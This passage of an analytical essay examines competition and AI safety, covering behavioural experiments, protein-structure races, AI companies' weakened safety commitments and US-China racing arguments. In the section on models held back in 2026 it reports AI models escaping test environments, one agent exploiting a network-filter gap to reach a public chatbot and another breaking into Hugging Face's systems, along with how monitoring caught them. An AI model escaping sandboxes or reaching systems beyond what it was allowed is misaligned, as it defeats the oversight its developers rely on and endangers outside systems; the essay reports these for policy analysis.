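Since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, the experiment can't show how people behave when their risks endanger others. Shared danger could make players more careful if they care about one another, or less careful if they ignore the harm they cause their rivals, as companies do in Gan's model. The stakes were also small, with a fixed payment of £2 and a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. People may treat losing a few pounds very differently from losing a company or their lives.

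The researchers also didn't vary the competition, so the experiment doesn't measure how much risk a race adds. Everyone had one rival and the same prize, and they might often have chosen the unsafe move even without a rival, since it paid more in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments with contests, which often found that people take greater risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the reward. The new experiment is consistent with those findings.

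### Forty-five experiments on competition and morals

An experiment that measures the effect of competition needs a comparison group that doesn't compete. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random and ran them at the same time. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 people to the competitive or the non-competitive version of one of these designs.

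The teams' designs varied widely. About half measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10p for each, and nobody checked their reports before paying them. In the competitive version, they earned another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another design, people in groups of 25 moved sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. The competitive version offered a £10 prize for the fastest.

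On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations, which is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If one person were drawn at random from each version, the one who had competed would have behaved worse about 52% of the time. Excluding four designs in which more people dropped out of one version than the other lowered the average to 0.066. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly.

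The results varied far more between designs than chance would explain. Competition clearly worsened behaviour in four designs and clearly improved it in one. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten designs of this kind. A single experiment, such as the AI race game, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, however many people take part.

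To find out what made the difference, Huber and colleagues compared designs with and without prize money, and designs where bad behaviour did or didn't help people win. Neither feature had a clear effect, though 45 designs are too few to rule one out. Participants were competing online against strangers for small sums, and cheating or giving little to charity is not the same as neglecting safety.

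One of the 45 teams did find a difference between winners and losers. It reported in The Conversation (2023) that people who lost a number-guessing contest became more dishonest by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. This fits the idea that falling behind makes people less scrupulous, but here too the researchers had not planned the analysis, and nobody had repeated it when they wrote.

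### Contested proteins

Scientists whose careers depend on publishing first have much more at stake. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records when they collected their data and when they submitted the finished structure. It also scores each structure on criteria such as how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. These scores are an unusually objective measure of how carefully the scientists worked.

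Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had solved before. They ranked the proteins by how often they predicted each structure would be cited, using only facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins near the top of the ranking were over 60% more likely than those near the bottom to have two teams racing to solve them. Scientists also finished the top-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, but with quality scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

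The gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aim to map as many proteins as possible and seldom publish papers. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these groups' work should get worse on important proteins by as much as ordinary laboratories' work does. It did get somewhat worse, but by about 0.4 standard deviations less. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition.

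A more direct comparison gives a less clear result. Proteins that two teams were known to be racing to solve were finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, whether or not one exists, and that the database shows only races in which both teams came close to finishing. That is plausible, but it means the evidence on quality comes mainly from comparing important proteins with unimportant ones.

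A survey experiment supports their explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them either that a rival team was almost certainly working on it or that one almost certainly wasn't. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without. The scientists with a rival planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, but 5 to 10% fewer repeat and additional experiments. They may have been reluctant to admit how much checking they would skip. Over 8,000 researchers in a wider range of sciences answered the same questions, and in most fields those with a rival also expected to work faster and check less.

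The reward for winning needn't be enormous for this to happen. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention.

Structural biologists once had an informal rule against such races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, often the hardest step, other teams usually left it to finish the work. The rule broke down as more scientists entered the field and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Scientists then became secretive about what they were working on.

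Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. On average, the best version appeared about four years after the original. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, though the highest figure counts every repeat, including those that didn't improve on the original.

### When competition saved lives

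Competition between English hospitals has had opposite effects on patients under different rules. In the 1990s, the public bodies that bought hospital care bargained over its price and had little information about its quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) compared hospitals by how many others lay within a 30-minute drive, and followed them from 1991 to 1999 as the government first encouraged competition and then discouraged it. Hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times, which were easy to see, but more of their heart-attack patients died. Propper and colleagues concluded that competing hospitals had let quality decline where nobody measured it.

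In 2006 the government began paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment and let every patient choose between five hospitals, according to *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A hospital could no longer win patients by charging less. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) studied 162 hospitals before and after the reform and compared areas where hospitals could easily compete with areas where they couldn't. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

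The two studies cover different periods, and other changes in the health service may account for part of the contrast. Still, they suggest that competition improves safety when customers can choose the safer product and a rival can't win them over by spending less on care. Competition between AI developers could likewise reduce faults that customers notice, but customers can't easily see cuts to research on rare catastrophes, and most victims would be people who never chose the product. Publishing the results of safety tests would make careful developers easier to recognise, but a careless one would lose business only if customers or regulators acted on the results.

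## What AI companies did with their safety promises under competition

Customers can't see how carefully an AI company guards against rare catastrophes, but since 2023 the leading companies have published promises about it. Some were specific enough for outsiders to compare with what the companies did once rivals caught up.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to study how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, its share of the total would fall to 4% if OpenAI's computing power increased fivefold.

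The team lasted about ten months. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike complained that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that experience would help them find the way, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Within weeks of dissolving the team, Altman announced a new Safety and Security Committee that he would lead, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. The committee would review decisions, which doesn't replace the work of a research team with its own computing power.

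OpenAI promised its Superalignment team four years of support but closed it within a year. It continued alignment research in other teams, so the closure doesn't show that its total spending on alignment fell. Competition may not have been the main cause either. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier, and the two might have parted even if OpenAI had no competitors.

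### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, links safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For a model with Critical capability, which could open up entirely new routes, it requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of a group of senior safety staff.

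The 2025 revision added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

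The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. A rival's system might carry a 5% chance of enabling a catastrophe, and OpenAI's system might carry the same chance if its safeguards were weakened. If the two dangers are independent, releasing both systems raises the risk to almost 10%. But if the same criminals would use whichever system was available, the second release adds almost nothing, and OpenAI could lower its safeguards without breaking its promise. This is the founders' replaceability argument, now part of a safety policy. The requirement to be more protective than the rival is also easy to meet when the rival is careless.

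On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. As the framework required, it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model to do so. This is good evidence that a written policy can affect a company's decisions even in a close race.

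The framework had worked less well a few weeks earlier, when a different unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A policy that depends on capability thresholds protects people only if the company measures capability correctly. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

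### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of safeguards that became stricter as models grew more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force that May, still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

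The policy had some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025. These include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company also published its own lapses, such as completing one set of tests three days late and using weak methods in others to draw out a model's full abilities.

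Anthropic loosened some of its requirements. In October 2024 it raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. In the month it introduced the stricter protections, it also narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users rather than from employees stealing a model. That argument is reasonable, but a standard is a weak constraint if the company can change it just before having to meet it.

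In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists the situations in which it still promises to delay or to match others.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
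| All rivals with highly capable models can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Close rivals are careless | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic's own list omits the last row, although that row describes the race that most people worry about. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the list doesn't cover. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause, but this does not commit it to pausing. The promise in the first row lasts only as long as the lead, much as the leading team's safety in "Racing to the Precipice" depends on how far ahead it is.

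A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI research by AI has helped double the rate of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test concerns the actual rate, so AI assistance that only makes up for slower progress elsewhere does not meet it. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. The estimate covered well-defined tasks, not capability as a whole, but it suggests that the promises could apply soon.

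### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic gave three main reasons in its announcement of the new policy. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, political interest had moved from safety towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

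These difficulties led to a weaker promise because of competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't build a required safeguard. A company without rivals could wait until the safeguard became possible, but Anthropic feared losing its place at the frontier to less careful developers. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" as well as a lack of regulation.

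Anthropic changed the policy before rivals had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. In the July version, it still writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The revision is evidence that Anthropic expected competition to make its promise too hard to keep, but not that competition had already led it to release a model it thought unsafe.

Critics still saw the revision as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all voluntary commitments by AI companies worthless, and many doubt that Anthropic will do anything that seriously interferes with its business plans. The revision weakens every similar promise, because a company can now expect to be forgiven for withdrawing one when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic replies that it could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher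 levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Admitting the problem was more honest than that, but Anthropic could also have actually kept the promise.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and the AI Safety Index

The most detailed comparison of the companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

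In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with 0.65, an F (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). No company scored above a C− for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping superintelligence under control. In December 2025, the companies had received only Ds and Fs in that area (Fortune, 2025). The small improvement may mean little, because the scores depend on the judgement of a few reviewers, who also decide how much weight to give each indicator.

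The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with extending its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misaligned AI and models it uses only internally. They also urged it to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments and found it unclear who could stop a release that its executives wanted. xAI also publishes a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Without such a procedure, xAI had promised very little, so it can't be said to have weakened its promise under pressure.

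According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had put anything durable in their place. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems even when that is "demonstrably unsafe". His warning about where conditional promises could lead is fair, but OpenAI's clause still rules out changes that would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

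The index measures policies, published tests and expert opinion, not how safe the models are, so a company can raise its score by publishing better documents. The institute has campaigned for slower development and hopes public grades will pressure companies to improve, though this doesn't make the grades wrong. Because of the June cut-off, the grades don't reflect OpenAI's pauses later in the summer, when it stopped some of its most advanced training despite having weakened its promises.

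### Testing time and spending on safety

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These press reports concern only one company, so they are weak evidence of an industry-wide trend. OpenAI says it needs automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which don't involve a major new training run.

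More frequent releases can shorten the test of each model without reducing the total amount of testing. Testing six models for a month each takes as long as testing one model for six months, but if a danger takes two months to discover, only the six-month test will find it. Automation can't always solve this problem. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with biological work, and reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

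Figures on how much companies devote to safety are even harder to compare. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require continuous monitoring when it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models need to run. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement, because the 20% doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing power. If the monitored activity took a quarter of that power, monitoring would take about 5%. The 20% is also separate from the fifth that OpenAI promised for alignment research in 2023.

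Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work in 2026, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report by 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper. That is a large group, but reliability work also includes keeping products running. Safety work can also grow while its share of a company's research falls. If a company grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 and its safety staff from 20 to 100, five times as many people work on safety, but their share drops from 20% to 10%. Whether the public is safer then depends on whether safety requires a certain number of safety researchers or enough of them to keep pace with everyone else.

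### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI's summer pause interrupted training for two weeks. The company also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements, and it moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. In mid-August, many workloads were still on hold until they met the new requirements.

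A second pause followed on 25 September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models. Five days earlier, an AI agent working on a search task had found a gap in the network filters of its test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper. OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the agent had escaped. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would continue training and testing only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

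Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got out of a test environment and reached real systems on the internet. It reassigned engineers, froze the settings of some training environments, and paused training it considered non-essential.

The two rivals each acted after accidents of their own, so the timing of their decisions doesn't show that either slowed because the other did. They also gave up less by pausing than they would have by withdrawing a product, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running during the September pause. A company may find it easier to delay its next model than to give up existing customers.

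Companies can also restrict who uses a finished model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Such a restriction can give defenders time to repair their systems, but only until another developer catches up. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued for giving trusted defenders wider access and wrote that such capabilities were unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long. If that forecast is right, a company's restraint can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it.

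### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long hoped for a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes its rivals safer by setting an example and competing on safety. Dario Amodei's fullest account of how this works is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen customers and journalists apply similar pressure, and companies can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

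This mechanism is plausible because the best AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that a rival can adopt without losing much time. But Amodei is recalling the success of his own strategy, and Anthropic mostly hears from people who accepted its offers. Researchers who chose a faster or better-paying company may have sent the opposite message.

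The public record supports part of his account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies have since introduced classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Lawmakers then drew on the safety frameworks, which GovAI, an independent research organization, describes as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. These laws turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, including for companies that don't care what recruits think. By May 2026 OpenAI had published a separate framework to explain how it complied with the Californian and European rules.

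Unconditional promises to pause did not last in the same way. A framework mainly takes staff time and a classifier rejects some requests, but a pause can make a company lose its lead. Companies seem to copy practices with small or moderate burdens more readily than they copy pauses, which would slow the race most. They can also copy each other in loosening restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral did.

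Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Leading, like founding a careful company, is worthwhile only if the influence on rivals lowers the risk by more than the faster pace raises it.

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and writes that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic is less confident in its announcement of the revised scaling policy. It claims to have improved its own safeguards and encouraged others to adopt similar policies, but concedes that the capability thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks. It had hoped such agreement would lead other companies and governments to act together.

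### How far competition was to blame

There is fairly good evidence that competition contributed to the weaker promises. Anthropic named it as a reason, OpenAI wrote a clause about its rivals into its framework, and Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. A company might blame its rivals to excuse a decision it wanted to make anyway. But the admission also hurt Anthropic, which attracts staff partly through its reputation for keeping such promises.

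The evidence on how much competition mattered is poor. Hill and Stein could compare thousands of proteins that attracted different amounts of competition, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Over the same few years, all of them had stronger rivals, more capable models, more money and a less sympathetic American government. Nobody has found a way to separate the effect of competition from the effects of the other changes.

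Some changes clearly had causes other than competition. Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards because it came to think that early levels of this ability were less dangerous than it had assumed. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in 2026 after an accident showed that it was underestimating its models. Legal deadlines encouraged companies to publish fuller frameworks, even while those companies weakened their promises to pause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI removed safety language from its mission statement while restructuring as a for-profit business. Investors' wishes may explain that change equally well as the threat from rivals.

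Competition also leaves companies a good deal of choice about safety. xAI and Anthropic sell similar products and compete for the same researchers, but their safety scores differ by two letter grades. The gap should be much smaller if competition alone determined how careful a developer was. The beliefs of a company's leaders, the people it hires and its earlier public promises must matter too.

Commercial rivalry is also hard to separate from rivalry between countries. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

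## The fear of losing to a rival state

Fear of a rival has driven a government to race before. In 1939, after German chemists had split the uranium atom, physicists in Britain and the United States began to worry that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and this fear led to the Manhattan Project. The German army had decided by 1942 that it could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this when they opened Los Alamos, their main weapons laboratory, in 1943. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project continued, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to save time than after the German surrender.

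### Why Joseph Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He explained his decision to leave in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. He had joined because he thought Hitler would use a bomb unless the Allies could threaten to use one too. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he saw no more reason to stay and left in December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

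Rotblat wrote that when he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

New reasons had replaced the original one, and people wanted to finish what they had started. AI developers who say they are hurrying because of China might likewise find another reason to hurry if China stopped. But the case doesn't show that the original fear was foolish, since nobody in 1941 could check what Germany was doing, or that the later reasons were bad, since the war with Japan was still killing many people. Rotblat was also describing other people's motives forty years later. The case does suggest that a government racing out of fear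 should decide in advance what evidence about its rival would make it slow down, and keep looking for that evidence.

### The argument for staying ahead of China

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind today's version of this fear: developers can build AGI soon, AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a country's safety depends on who gains that power, and a rival is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, if democracies slow down, an authoritarian state might take the lead and could use AI to control its own people and overpower other countries, perhaps permanently. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because it would destroy most of humanity's prospects.

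Many influential people accept some version of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei shares the fear but called for slower development. In the same essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

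People who fear both extinction and dictatorship have to compare the two. Suppose that by slowing down, the United States would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, whoever wins, but raise China's chance of building superintelligence first from 20% to 50%. If a Chinese victory would destroy half of the future's value, slowing down is a mistake, because it lowers the expected value from 72% to 64% of the best possible outcome. If a Chinese victory would destroy only a tenth, slowing down raises the expected value from 78% to 81%. The choices are equally good if the loss is about 19%. "Racing to the Precipice" calls this loss "enmity", and much of the disagreement about China is about how large the loss would be.

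### The lead as a budget

That example assumes that any slowdown improves China's chance of winning, but a country with a lead can slow down for a while before a rival overtakes it. The research group Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to fourteen months. The estimate compares published models, so the American lead may be longer if American companies hold back more of their best systems than Chinese companies do.

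A country that is six months ahead can delay its work by at most six months to take extra care before its rival catches up. It could do this by stopping for six months or by working at half speed for a year. The possible delay is shorter if the rival can copy the leader's models or steal its secrets. The table shows this for a leader that stops completely, on the assumption that a successful theft lets the rival catch up at once.

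| What the rival does | How long a six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Continues at its usual speed | 6 months |
| Advances 50% faster by copying | 4 months |
| Has a 10% chance each month of stealing the leader's model | 4.4 months on average |
| Copies and tries to steal | 3.3 months on average |

Distillation and theft are both real problems. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which it can often reach through an ordinary customer account. A company can largely prevent this by not releasing its model, but a spy could still steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined attacks by a powerful state. Better security would give the United States more time to be careful without anyone having to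 build AI faster. Limits on selling advanced chips to China could do the same, but the US government has repeatedly loosened them.

The time a lead provides is also more useful at some points than at others. In Bostrom's scenario with a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, six months of research before AGI would remove about 2.5% of the remaining risk, while six months immediately afterwards would remove about 36%. If he is right, a country should save its lead until AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner argued on similar grounds that the United States should compete fiercely, so that it could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make superintelligence safe.

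In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several hopeful assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American safety rules or lose a confrontation that did only bearable damage. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States. Above all, the American government would have to want to give up some of its lead for the sake of safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants this, and a president who mainly wants to stay ahead will never think the moment is right.

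An American company can't use the whole national lead to slow down by itself either. If its closest American competitor is two months behind, it will lose first place after a two-month delay, however far behind China is. The companies could use the rest of the six months only if they all slowed down together.

### How racing could defeat its purpose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They describe five kinds of catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

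- A misaligned AI takes power from humans.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of disruptions leaves societies too weak to recover.
- People gradually hand over control to AI because competition rewards them for it.

Technical work on alignment directly addresses only the risk of misaligned AI. If each of the five catastrophes had an independent 5% chance of happening, the total risk would be about 23%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and time for people to adapt, all of which are harder to get during a race. The risks are probably not independent, though. For instance, an AI that reliably obeys its owners is less likely to take over but more useful to a would-be dictator.

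The danger of war includes nuclear war. Countries with nuclear weapons deter attacks because some of their missiles and submarines would survive to strike back. If AI helped a rival find those weapons, or leaders merely believed it could, a country might keep its forces on higher alert and react to ambiguous warnings. Autonomous weapons and AI advisers could also leave commanders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so two countries could each go to war expecting to win.

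The prize for winning may also be smaller than supporters of a race expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A close rival could also catch up by stealing a model, or delay the leader by sabotage. Military power may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to produce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone in their version of the prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 3, the same payoff each country gets if both go slowly.

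They conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant choice, but with these payoffs a country should still race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back. It does equally well by racing or going slowly if its rival goes slowly, and better by racing if its rival races. The case for restraint comes from their final table, where they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would make AI safer and war less likely. A country should then go slowly if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little, but their conclusion requires mutual restraint to be worth more than winning alone.

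Their last objection is that racing provokes the rival, which may conclude that it has to hurry too or that an agreement is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. If they are right, American leaders who hurry because they fear a race could start one.

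Rendall and colleagues group the dangers into three: the United States could lose the race, the race could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of superintelligence. They note that states have faced the first two in earlier arms races, but never the third. They are cautious about predicting war, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a race would raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and the new paper develops the same case, so it isn't independent support.

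### If China will not wait

Defenders of racing can reply that nobody knows what China's leaders intend. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of them, including AI companies, benefit from that story. But public speeches and freely available models reveal little about a secret programme. The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, but American analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's. In 1949 they thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

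China also doesn't need to race in order to overtake a country that stops. If it is six months behind and continues at its normal speed, it will take the lead after six months. This is the best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and it holds even if China has no plan to dominate the world with AI. However, it is an argument only against a slowdown that lasts longer than the lead, so it is no reason to refuse a three-month delay when the lead is six months and reasonably secure.

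A short lead could also become decisive if AI speeds up AI research. If research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be equivalent to five years of progress at the earlier pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that AI improving this quickly would be much harder to control, so perhaps no country would end up in charge. Their answer is persuasive if alignment is difficult, but if alignment is easy, the leading country might well gain the power that supporters of racing expect.

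They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a country can influence its rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The threat might slow everyone down for a time, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

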